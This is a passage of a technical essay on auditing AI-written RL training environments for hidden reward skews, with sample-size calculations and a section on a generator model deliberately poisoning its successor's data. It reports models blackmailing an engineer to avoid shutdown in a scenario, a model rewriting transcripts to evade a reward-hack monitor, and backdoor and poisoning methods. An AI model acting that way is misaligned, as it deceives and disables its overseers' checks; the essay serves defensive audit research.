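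Goodfire also grouped the data by generator. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing the data from the four worst reduced the behavior by 84% without lowering the score on a math benchmark. This is encouraging for suites with several generators, because a developer usually knows which model wrote each environment. But those four models may have supplied more than 30,000 pairs, so the result doesn't prove that grouping by generator is more efficient than ranking individual pairs.

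*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) used the same method on a different trait, sycophancy, and found no reduction after removing 60,000 pairs. This suggests that the cause was spread across much of the data.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found the same problem with several traits. They fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo model on about 25,000 examples, then used several attribution methods to estimate which examples were most responsible for traits such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and validating people's feelings. Removing the top 10% and retraining generally weakened a trait no more than removing a random 10%. Refusal of harmful requests was the main exception.

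Faulty attribution methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation. On a test dataset where half of the examples were bad financial advice, a language-model judge flagged 97% of the bad examples, and removing the examples it flagged reduced misaligned answers from 18.7% to zero. But in the main experiment, even removing every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of answers with bold text. Training on coding problems alone also produced many of the traits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned them as part of a general assistant persona, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations would bring them out.

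If needless caveats arose that way, removing the environments that reward them might not remove the trait. A factorial design could show this, because all eight effects would be small even though the trait appeared in every run.

### Notes to "the reviewer"

Some traits contain clues to their origin. Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It concluded that the habit had spread from environments whose prompts did mention one. In February 2026, Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned the habit, then changed the environments and resumed training.

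The wording and timing make this explanation convincing. It would be stronger with a run from the same checkpoint that left out only the suspected environments, because Anthropic also wanted to stop the model from exploiting its honesty reward with caveats. If neither habit returned after the restart, that would be evidence that the changes worked as a whole, but it would not show which one mattered.

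The case also shows why a developer shouldn't assume that a trait came from the group of environments where it is most visible. The notes appeared in environments that gave the model no reason to write them, so a developer who counted notes in each group could have repaired the wrong environments.

Starting retraining experiments from a recent checkpoint greatly reduces the compute they need. Sixteen runs of three days each would use as much compute as 48 days of the original run, rather than 16 times the compute of the whole run. Such short runs can only explain traits that develop within those three days.

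### Blackmail and pretraining

A trait can also come from outside the suite. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in *Teaching Claude Why*. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior, other training might have generalized badly, or the safety training might have had gaps that left the model acting on what it had learned in pretraining.

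They concluded that the third explanation was largely responsible. At the time, nearly all safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, while the blackmail scenario required the model to act as an agent. The model seemed to treat the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and to behave as an AI in fiction might. In a related test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

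Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few of these documents resembled the test. Misalignment fell faster during reinforcement learning when Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the safety environments, even though the users' requests stayed the same and the tools were of no use.

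This evidence supports the diagnosis but doesn't rule out the alternatives. A remedy can work without addressing the original cause. For example, better safety training might suppress a habit that came from coding rewards. Kutasov and colleagues also argue that, since alignment improved during reinforcement learning, rewards weren't the cause. But that experiment used environments meant to teach harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about environments that teach other skills. A direct test would compare runs with and without those environments. Anthropic now makes this comparison as standard practice when it suspects a particular environment.

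Testing the model at several stages of training takes less compute and can show whether a trait existed before reinforcement learning. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested for sycophancy this way in three families of open models. Much of the sycophancy was present by the end of pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and later preference training often had little effect on it. In two of the families, the supervised and preference data were about equally sycophantic on average, but there was far more supervised data.

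If blackmail resulted from a gap in the safety training, leaving out existing groups one at a time would not have revealed the cause, because the relevant environments were missing from the suite. A developer who suspects a gap can add a new group, such as safety environments with tools, to the factorial design and check whether the trait is less common in the eight runs that include it.

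## How small a skew can an audit detect, and at what cost?

With 16 training runs, the factorial design can detect a group of environments that changes a trait by about 4 percentage points. Measuring reward slopes requires no training, and an auditor can calculate beforehand how many environments it will take to detect a skew of a given size.

### The sample size for an average slope

Suppose an auditor draws n environments at random, learns the exact slope for needless caveats in each one, and compares the average slope with the intended average. If the slopes have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of their average is σ/√n. Testing at the 5% level, the auditor reports a skew when the average slope is more than 1.96 standard errors from the intended average.

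If the true skew is δ, the averages from repeated audits will form a bell curve centered δ away from the intended value. About 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its center. For the test to have 80% power, δ must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.8, standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ/√n and solving for n gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ².

In the example suite, σ is 0.10 and the skew δ is 0.01, so the auditor needs 7.84 × 0.01 / 0.0001, or 784 environments. Halving δ quadruples the sample, to 3,136 for a skew of 0.005. Detecting a skew of 0.001 would take 78,400 environments, nearly eight times as many as the suite contains, so a sample of that size makes sense only for a claim about the generator.

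An audit with 80% power misses one skew in five. A developer who plans to train on the suite if the audit finds nothing may prefer 95% power, which raises the required sample size from 784 to about 1,300.

The auditor must also estimate σ, usually from a small pilot. An estimate from 50 environments will typically be off by about 10%, which changes the required sample by about 20%. The formula is less reliable if a few broken environments cause the whole skew. If 100 of the 10,000 environments each have a slope of 1, a sample of 784 will contain about eight of them on average but could easily contain four or twelve, and the estimated skew will vary accordingly.

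### Noise in each slope

Auditors rarely know a slope exactly. Suppose they estimate each one from 100 episodes with pass-or-fail rewards, 50 with a needless caveat and 50 without. A pass-or-fail reward has a variance of at most 0.25, so the estimated slope has an error variance of at most 0.25/50 + 0.25/50 = 0.01. At that maximum, it equals the variance of the true slopes, so the required sample doubles to 1,568 environments, or 156,800 episodes. For comparison, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) used about 128,000 episodes in an entire training run with small models.

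*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general version of the formula for comparing two models on a set of test questions. Part of the variance comes from the choice of questions and part from randomness in the answers. Repeating each question reduces only the second part, so it stops helping once that part is small. In one example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

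An auditor estimating slopes can use either more environments or more episodes in each. If each environment has m pass-or-fail episodes and half of them show the behavior, the error variance of each environment's slope is at most 1/m. Detecting a skew of 0.01 then takes 784 + 78,400/m environments.

| Episodes per environment | Environments needed | Total episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8,624 | 86,240 |
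| 20 | 4,704 | 94,080 |
| 100 | 1,568 | 156,800 |
| 1,000 | 863 | about 863,000 |

Spreading the episodes over many environments takes less work overall, unless each environment is hard to set up. Running eight episodes in each of 10,000 environments, or 80,000 in total, is enough to detect a skew of 0.01 in the suite itself. GRPO training with groups of eight would generate that many in its first pass through the suite, so a developer could run the test on the training log. But the policy changes during that pass and may not show the behavior often enough.

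Auditing rare behaviors requires much larger samples. If only 5 of the 100 episodes in each environment contain a caveat, the error variance rises to about 0.053 and the auditor needs about 4,900 environments. Telling the reference policy to add a caveat in half of its episodes avoids the increase.

An audit can need far fewer episodes with rubric scores than with pass-or-fail rewards. If the scores of similar attempts have a standard deviation of 0.10, eight attempts per environment give an error variance of only 0.005. The auditor then needs 1,176 environments and 9,408 episodes.

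### Comparing two suites

If the auditor compares one suite with another, they have to estimate two averages, and the variance of the difference is twice that of a single average. Even with exact slopes, detecting a difference of 0.01 requires 1,568 environments from each suite.

Matched pairs can greatly reduce the required sample size. Suppose each environment in one suite has a close counterpart in the other, such as an edited copy, and the paired slopes have a correlation of 0.8. The difference within a pair then has a variance of 2 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.004, and about 314 pairs are enough. Two suites that different models wrote independently may have no such pairs.

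Pairing doesn't remove the noise caused by running separate episodes. An auditor who runs 100 pass-or-fail episodes in each environment needs 1,882 pairs, or 3,136 environments from each suite without pairing. Scoring the same finished attempts under both versions of a rubric avoids most of this noise.

These calculations depend on accurate standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. An auditor whose standard errors were half their true size would plan for a quarter of the sample needed.

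### Searching many behaviors

Testing more features requires a larger sample, but the sample grows much more slowly than the number of features. With 500 features, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0001, so the 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.89. The number of environments needed rises from 784 to (3.89 + 0.84)² × 100, or about 2,240. Testing 1,000 features would take about 2,400.

If the auditor first narrows the list to 20 candidates using separate data, about 1,500 environments are enough to test them. But this first step requires an additional sample and may miss a real skew.

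*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates sample sizes and corrects for every comparison it runs, including any the researcher might not have planned to report. It can also use simulation when test items are related.

### Related environments

The sample sizes above assume independent environments. When the environments come from 50 templates, the auditor has to account for the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in slopes that lies between templates. When this correlation is 0.05, two environments from the same template are only slightly more alike than two from different templates.

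A sample of n environments spread evenly over 50 templates includes n/50 from each. By the same formula as for episodes from one environment, its effective size is

n / (1 + (n/50 − 1) × 0.05).

For the effective size to equal 784, n must be about 3,450. Even the full suite of 10,000 has an effective size of only 913, and adding more environments from the same templates could not raise it above 50/0.05, or 1,000. This limits how small a skew in the generator the auditor can detect.

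| Intraclass correlation | Largest effective sample from 50 templates | Smallest detectable skew in the generator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.009 |
| 0.10 | 500 | 0.013 |
| 0.30 | 167 | 0.022 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.040 |

The only way past this limit is to get more templates. At a correlation of 0.05, detecting a skew of 0.005 in the generator would take at least 157 templates.

No one seems to have published an intraclass correlation for reward slopes. In studies of teaching programs and clinical sites, intraclass correlations usually range from 0.01 to 0.10, according to *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*. They can be much higher in language-model tests. Miller found that accounting for related questions made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and 1.88 times larger on MGSM, which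 translates 250 math questions into ten languages. If the groups are about equal in size, these figures imply correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.3. These correlations are for test scores, though, and reward slopes may vary less between templates than difficulty does.

The limit doesn't apply to claims about the suite itself. If an auditor draws the same number of environments from each of the 50 templates, differences between templates add no sampling error, and only the variance within templates remains. Then 15 environments per template, or 750 in total, are enough to detect a skew of 0.01. For a claim about the generator, the same 750 environments would have an effective sample size of only about 440.

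*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of questions like them. An audit report should likewise specify whether its margin of error applies to the suite or the generator.

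### Testing with no hypothesis

An auditor may want to know whether a suite differs in any way from what the developer requested. Suppose every environment belongs to one of k categories, and the developer specified how common each should be. The auditor wants to distinguish a generator that follows the specification from one whose total variation distance from it is at least ε. This distance is the smallest share of environments that would have to change category to make the two distributions match.

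The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) describes Paninski's proof that any reliable test needs on the order of √k/ε² samples. The reason is easiest to see when all k categories should be equally common and the auditor counts the pairs of sampled environments that fall in the same category. A sample of n has about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/k, so about n²/(2k) matches should occur, with a standard deviation of about n/√(2k). A departure of size ε raises the expected number of matches by a factor of at least 1 + 4ε². This increase stands out from chance variation only when n is on the order of √k/ε² or more.

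No other test can do substantially better. If we pair up the categories and flip a coin to decide which one in each pair is slightly more common, an auditor who doesn't know the results of the flips learns nothing from a pair that contributes only one item to the sample. The survey also describes Goldreich's proof that testing against any other known distribution is harder by at most a constant factor.

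Comparing two unknown generators can take more samples. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) gives the requirement as the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), again up to a constant. By the formula in *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (2017), lowering the allowed error probability from 5% to 0.01% increases the sample by only about 75% when there are many categories.

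If an auditor records 20 yes-or-no attributes of each environment, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations, and detecting an arbitrary departure of 0.10 would take on the order of 100,000 environments. Testing each attribute separately for a change of 10 percentage points would take fewer than 400, even with a Bonferroni correction, and testing all 190 pairs of attributes would take about 500. These tests need far fewer environments because they don't cover departures that appear only in combinations of three or more attributes.

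The bound is a worst case over every possible departure. The MMD and classifier tests can succeed with much smaller samples when the difference has a simple pattern, but no test can detect every difference with samples that small. The bound applies to the generator rather than a finished suite, because a program can count the categories of all 10,000 environments exactly. Generating another 100,000 environments for the test would cost just under $60,000 at the price reported for Agent World Model, excluding the cost of measuring rewards.

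### What each method costs

The table applies these calculations to the example suite, assuming that a person takes 5 minutes to read an environment and 15 minutes to work out a slope. Except in the first row, the smallest detectable effect is one that the method has about an 80% chance of detecting. The episode counts assume that environments are independent and that half of the attempts show each behavior.

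| Method | What it detects | Smallest detectable effect | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 300 random environments | A fault that readers recognize | A fault in 1% of environments, with a 95% chance of seeing one | 25 reading hours |
| Two readers coding 400 environments from each of two suites | A difference in how common an attribute is | About 8.5 percentage points | 133 reading hours |
| Machine screen of the whole suite, with 400 human checks | An excess of faulty environments | About 2.5 percentage points | 33 reading hours and 10,000 machine readings |
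| Machine estimates of every slope, with 400 human checks | A skew for one named behavior | 0.007 | 100 reading hours and 10,000 machine readings |
| Eight rubric-scored attempts in each of 1,176 environments | A skew for one named behavior | 0.01 | 9,408 episodes |
| Eight pass-or-fail attempts in all 10,000 environments | A skew for one named behavior | 0.01 | 80,000 episodes |
| Eight rubric-scored attempts in 2,352 environments from each of two suites | A difference between average slopes | 0.01 | 37,632 episodes |
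| Eight rubric-scored attempts in each of 3,359 environments | A skew for any of 500 named behaviors | 0.01 | About 27,000 episodes |
| Deleting one rubric line in 400 environments and rescoring eight attempts in each | The line's effect on the average slope | 0.003 | 3,200 rescored attempts |
| Classifier tested on 2,000 environments | Any difference in text that the classifier can learn | A true accuracy of about 53% | Training one classifier |
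| Factorial experiment with eight groups | A group's effect on a trait | 4.2 percentage points | 16 training runs |

Human reviewers would need 196 hours to estimate 784 slopes by hand, and most would probably struggle to judge a difference of a few hundredths of a point. Their time is better spent checking machine estimates and looking for faults nobody has identified yet.

### How large a skew matters?

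A developer can choose δ by deciding how much change in the trait is acceptable. As in the earlier example, under a KL penalty of strength β, the log-odds of a caveat shift by the average slope divided by β, so the largest acceptable slope is β times the largest acceptable shift.

Suppose the policy initially adds needless caveats 10% of the time, and the developer will accept up to 12%. That is a shift of 0.205 in log-odds. With β at 0.1, the developer can accept an average slope of up to 0.020, and an audit needs about 190 exact slopes to detect anything larger. With β at 0.04, the limit is 0.008 and the audit needs about 1,170. With β at 0.01, the limit is 0.002 and the audit needs a sample nearly twice the size of the suite, so the auditor would have to measure every environment.

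This calculation assumes that training runs until the policy reaches its optimum and that the policy adds caveats at the same rate everywhere. It gives no limit without a KL penalty, because any positive slope would then favor adding a caveat every time.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion in a mathematical model of GRPO with an unreliable checker. They define J as the probability that a correct answer earns the reward minus the probability that an incorrect one does. J is therefore the reward slope for correctness. In their model, any positive J eventually drives accuracy to 100% and any negative J drives it to zero. The size of J affects only the speed, so halving it roughly doubles the training needed. They found the predicted reversal in experiments with programming tasks when J changed sign.

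If the same model holds for caveats, a slope of 0.01 could be enough for the favored behavior to take over the policy, though perhaps not before training ends. In the simplest version of the model, a behavior's growth is proportional to [p(1 − p)]², where p is the share of attempts that show it. A behavior that appears in 1% of attempts grows at less than 1/600 the rate of one that appears in half of them. Random variation in the policy's attempts can also make a behavior more or less common, as genetic drift does with a trait in a small population.

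### Evidence linking slope to trait

The most direct evidence comes from Clark, Martin and Mahowald's *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026). They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could correctly phrase each sentence in a shorter or longer way, for instance by omitting or including an optional "that." They then varied a penalty on length, which amounts to varying the slope for the shorter phrasing.

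Without a KL penalty, all three training runs at every length penalty tested ended up producing the shorter version almost every time. With no length penalty, the share of shorter versions ended anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random seed, as expected from drift. With a KL penalty, the preference for the shorter version increased more gradually as the length penalty grew. These results are close to what the two models above predict. But the task offered little else to learn and nothing that rewarded the longer version, so a large suite with mixed incentives may behave differently.

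In the hint experiment by Soubki and colleagues, the policy learned to follow wrong hints at a slope of about 0.33 but not at zero. They tested nothing in between, so we don't know whether it would learn to do so at a slope of 0.01. They also tracked 15 features inside a model during math training. Features that initially occurred with higher rewards generally became stronger, but the size of the change varied, and most of it happened in the first few updates. They describe the Price equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast future ones.

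Equal slopes can also have different consequences. Egashira and colleagues trained models on decimal arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a chosen word. The models initially solved about 20% of the problems, so including the word raised the average reward by roughly 0.8, whichever word was chosen. When the word was "Certainly," the OLMo model added it to mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy improved but did not reach the usual level. When the word was "python," the model wrote code-like text with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. The outcome depended mainly on how common the associated behavior was at the start and whether it tended to occur with correct answers. An auditor should therefore report a behavior's slope, its starting frequency, and its relation to real success.

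Some checker errors give training almost no useful gradient. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on 250 tasks with either the original tests, about three per task, or a stricter set of about a hundred. In the main experiment, with five training runs per test set, the stricter tests improved performance on new tasks by only 0.20 percentage points, with an upper bound of 0.75. Zhang notes that the experiment could not reliably detect true differences between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

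A check that required much less compute did predict where training would reward wrong programs. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the starting model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. That count had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded attempts in training that failed the stricter tests. The share didn't grow as training continued. One reason may be that correct and incorrect programs that passed the original tests received the same reward, so the reward used in GRPO didn't favor the incorrect ones. The weak tests were a defect, but they didn't measurably reduce the model's ability in these short runs.

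Preference training also offers some evidence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) varied the strength of an added incentive for poetic language, applied only to creative-writing prompts. The model's writing became more poetic on those prompts and stayed nearly the same elsewhere. By contrast, goblin references in OpenAI's models spread beyond the rewarded personality.

No published experiment appears to have varied the average slope across a large suite in small steps and measured the resulting trait, so a threshold like 0.01 is still a planning assumption. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic's report on its 80 hackable environments, covers only a strong incentive to cheat.

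The experiment would need repeated runs because results vary between seeds. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a study of reward hacking, used four or five runs for each condition. Suppose a developer edited the example suite's rubrics to give average slopes of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 for needless caveats, then trained four policies on each version. With a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between seeds, these 16 runs would have 80% power to detect a rise in the trait of about 1.4 points for every 0.01 of slope. If the trait jumped instead of rising steadily, as it did in Clark and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the four averages could show roughly where the jump occurred.

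## What if the model that wrote the environments is hiding the skew?

The methods described so far are mostly meant to find accidental skews. A generator could also try to give its successor a certain trait and disguise the environments responsible. No developer appears to have reported a model doing this, but models now write much of the material that later models train on, so auditors need to know which checks would still work if one did.

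### Anthropic's analysis

Anthropic's pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025) listed poisoning future models' training data among the ways a model could cause serious harm, as did its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* discusses how Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic uses heavily to generate data, might do this. The concern is deliberate tampering, so the analysis leaves out traits that pass to a successor by accident, as in subliminal learning.

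To give its successor a consistent hidden goal, the model would have to write enough poisoned data to change the successor's behavior. Each item would have to be too subtle to be clear proof of tampering, and the total amount of suspicious data too small to prompt an investigation. These requirements conflict because subtler items probably have weaker effects, so the model would need more of them. Anthropic thinks that much simpler data could make the successor misbehave only in certain contexts, but that the model would struggle to write the code for such a dataset without alerting automated monitors.

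Anthropic doubts this will happen mainly because Mythos Preview probably has no inclination to do it, which the company rates as a "moderate" mitigating factor. Anthropic has seen essentially no sign of a suitable motive. The model would also have to act repeatedly, because a single transcript can't hold enough data. In a separate test of secrecy, none of the recent Claude models could reliably keep a password from an investigator over long conversations.

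Anthropic rates data review as only a "weak" mitigating factor. Automatic filters cover much of the training data, and staff regularly check some by hand. Anthropic expects this to catch most attempts to add egregiously harmful material or large amounts of suspicious material, but can't rule out other attempts. It gives the same rating to future safeguards, such as better ways to compare models and trace a model's traits to its training data. Attribution experiments have had mixed results, which supports that caution.

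### The August report and METR's review

The August 2026 *Risk Report* keeps data poisoning on its list of pathways, which has grown from six to eight. Anthropic argues in the report that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, because a capable backdoor would be hard to insert undetected and few people would have a motive. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, notes that "engineered" includes data poisoning. The report therefore considers both a current model poisoning its successor's data and somebody having poisoned the current model's own data.

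Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" in April to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's individual arguments still pointed to a very low risk, but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

METR published an outside assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess is that the risk is indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They call the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think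 Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. If the reviewers are right about why the risk is low, those reasons will weaken as models improve, and developers will need checks that work even if the generator is capable and misaligned.

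### What random selection still guarantees

A hostile author can't influence a random draw that happens after the suite is final. The 95% chance that 300 random draws will include a fault present in 1% of environments is therefore the same for a deliberate fault as for an accidental one. To keep this guarantee, the auditor should work in a fixed order:

1. Freeze the complete suite, including shared scoring code and grading models, and record its cryptographic hash. This is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file.
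2. Choose the random seed only after that, using a source the generator can't predict or read, such as dice.
3. Check the hash again before training, to confirm that the policy will train on the suite that people audited.

The author can still affect whether readers recognize what they see. If a fraction p of environments have the fault and readers recognize a fraction r of them, the chance of finding at least one in n draws is

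1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ.

If 1% of the environments are faulty and readers check 300 drawn at random, they have a 93% chance of catching at least one faulty environment if they recognize nine faults in ten. The chance falls to 26% if they recognize only one in ten.

Anthropic measured a similar loss in the monitor that reads its training episodes. Researchers took reward hacks that the monitor reliably detected and had Mythos Preview rewrite the transcripts to make the hacks less noticeable. A single rewrite reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still detected every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When the model was allowed up to 50 edits and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

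Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train its models against this monitor. The result is still a good reason to keep audit findings from the generator. A developer whose pipeline already returns error messages to the generator could easily start returning audit findings too.

Random selection also keeps the estimate of an average reward slope unbiased, whether the model that wrote the environments spreads a skew over the whole suite or puts it all in a few environments. The usual margin of error is less dependable, because it is calculated from the variation in the sample. If a few extreme environments cause the whole skew, a sample may contain none of them, and the estimate will then look more precise than it is.

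Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that holds for any arrangement of slopes between −1 and 1:

margin = √(2 × ln(40) / n)

at the 95% level. A margin of 0.01 would take about 74,000 exact slopes, compared with about 380 under the usual formula with a standard deviation of 0.10. For a suite of 10,000, the auditor would do better to measure every environment.

Prediction-powered inference also works even if the machine deliberately gives false scores, as long as those scores are final before the sample is drawn and people judge the sample correctly. The margin of error can still be too small when the machine's errors are rare and large. The correction based on sensitivity and specificity offers less protection, because a hostile model could write environments that the screen misjudges more often than those in the calibration set.

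### Tests that the author can foresee

An earlier audit report in its training data, or a developer's list of forbidden habits in its instructions, could reveal to the model that wrote the environments that the auditor will measure caveats. The model could then leave caveats alone and skew something else, and a larger sample of caveat slopes wouldn't reveal it.

Anthropic guards against a related problem in its alignment tests by never training against its outermost layer of monitoring and auditing, or using that layer to develop fixes. When staff find a problem through this layer, they build a separate, simple test to work with and make the repair with data that appears in neither. An auditor could similarly keep some features private and add others after the developer has frozen the suite.

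However, secrecy can fail. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal documents and code and had it review a draft of the August report. According to The Next Web, the model criticized the report for relying on a data-exclusion mechanism that had failed repeatedly, and pointed out that some evaluations had leaked into training data.

An auditor who tests many features has less need to keep the choice of features secret. If the model skews one of 500 features and the auditor tests a random 20, the audit has at most a 4% chance of including the skewed one. Testing all 500 takes only about three times as many environments as testing one, so the auditor usually has little reason to test only a few. The model could still skew a feature outside the 500.

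### A small, fixed number of items

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how much poisoned data it takes to create a backdoor. They used a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough for every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the poisoned documents made up a much smaller share of its data.

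The main experiments were on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and none used reinforcement learning. An environment can reinforce only what the policy already does at least occasionally. The number of environments needed for a backdoor could therefore be very different, and nobody appears to have measured it.

If a fixed number of poisoned environments is enough to skew the trained model, they are harder to find in a larger suite. The table gives the number of random draws needed for a 95% chance of including at least one.

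| Poisoned environments | Draws from a suite of 10,000 | Draws from a suite of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | About 120 | About 12,000 |
| 50 | About 580 | About 58,000 |
| 10 | About 2,600 | About 259,000 |

Reading 12,000 environments at five minutes each would take 1,000 hours, and readers would still have to recognize the few poisoned ones. If they recognized only half, they would need to read about 24,000.

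Measuring average slopes is even less useful here. If each of the 250 environments had the largest possible slope, 1, together they would add only 0.00025 to the average across a million environments. With the usual standard deviation of 0.10, detecting a skew that small would take about 1.25 million slopes measured without error, more than the suite contains.

Screening by machine can greatly reduce the number of environments people need to read. Suppose a screen flags 90% of the poisoned environments and 0.1% of the others. About 225 of its 1,225 flags would be correct, and people would need to read only about 15 random flagged environments for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. If the model that wrote the environments hid the skew carefully enough to reduce the screen's sensitivity to 5%, they would need to read a little over 200. If the screen missed all 250 poisoned environments,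 reading every flagged environment would find none of them, so people should also read a random sample of the environments it passed.

Finding one poisoned environment may be enough to expose the rest. Anthropic expects that catching a fairly low percentage of attempts to insert hidden security flaws in code would probably prevent serious harm. A confirmed case of tampering in a suite would likewise justify stopping training and examining everything else the same generator wrote.

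### Screening with a related model

A screen that uses the generator or a closely related model may miss problems that the generator was instructed or trained to treat as normal. If the generator is hostile, a related model might share its goal and leave faults unreported. Anthropic's power-seeking screen has this limitation because it used an early version of the model that was to train on the environments.

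A second screen helps only to the extent that it catches faults the first one misses. If two screens each miss 10% of faults independently, only 1% will get past both. But if the second misses 60% of the faults the first missed, 6% will. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often agree on wrong answers, which suggests that even screens from different companies won't be fully independent.

Related models can still be useful reviewers. The Claude model that reviewed Anthropic's August report stated its conflict of interest, then criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. People could check that criticism against the record. If the model had found nothing wrong, its approval would have been much weaker evidence. An auditor can likewise follow up a related model's flags but give little weight to a clean result unless people or an unrelated model reach it too.

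### Undetectable backdoors

A developer can't always rely on testing the trained policy for hidden behavior instead of auditing the suite. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that someone who trains a classifier can add a backdoor that no test could find in a feasible amount of time by giving the classifier inputs and looking at its outputs. The proof relies on standard assumptions from cryptography.

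"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a stronger result for certain simple kinds of model. Even an examiner with the model's complete parameters and training data can't efficiently distinguish the backdoored version from an honestly trained one.

These theorems assume that the attacker controls training and hands over the finished model. In an environment suite, the generator writes the tasks and rewards, but the developer runs the training. So the theorems don't show that a generator could plant such a backdoor through environments alone, or that an auditor who examined those environments would miss it. The stronger result also doesn't cover large language models.

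The theorems also concern behavior that appears only on specially chosen inputs. If a policy adds needless caveats to ordinary summaries, anyone can detect this by counting the caveats. Testing the policy can therefore reveal a general trait, but a clean result can't exclude a backdoor. The theorems don't rule out defenses that make a backdoor harmless without detecting it.

### Several generators

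Using several generators limits how much of the suite any one of them can influence, and lets the auditor compare them. The developer should assign tasks to generators at random, so that no generator can choose its subjects and differences in reward between generators are unlikely to come from differences in their tasks.

Suppose five generators each write 2,000 environments for the example suite, and one adds 0.05 to the reward for needless caveats, which raises the suite's average slope by 0.01. An auditor who measures 200 exact slopes from each generator will find the suite's average about three standard errors from zero. The difference between the hostile generator and the other four will be about six standard errors, so comparing generators gives much clearer evidence from the same 1,000 environments and identifies which generator to investigate. If each generator works from only a few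 templates, the standard errors will be larger.

Comparing the five generators can't reveal a skew they all share, so models with a common ancestor are a poor choice. Splitting the work among them also does little against poisoning that takes only a fixed number of examples, such as 250, because each generator would still write 200,000 of a million environments.

### Planted test cases

Auditors can measure how well their review works by planting environments with known faults. A separate team writes these environments and mixes them in with the ones under review, without telling the reviewers which are planted. If the reviewers find 27 of 30, their estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval of about 73% to 98%. A cautious auditor could plan on 73%, which raises the number of random draws needed to find a fault in 1% of environments from 300 to about 410.

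Planted cases can test the whole process, from the first machine flag to the final human decision. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags, which a test of the screen alone would have counted as successes.

Software engineers have used planted faults to estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 15 of 30 planted faults and also find 8 real ones, they have probably found about half of the real faults, which suggests a total of 16. This assumes that real and planted faults are equally hard to find. A hostile author's faults may be harder to find, which would make the estimate too low.

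The team should therefore use cases at several levels of difficulty and report a separate detection rate for each level. People should write some of the cases, and a capable model unrelated to both the generator and the screen should write some. Even the hardest cases measure detection only for the kinds of fault the team thought of.

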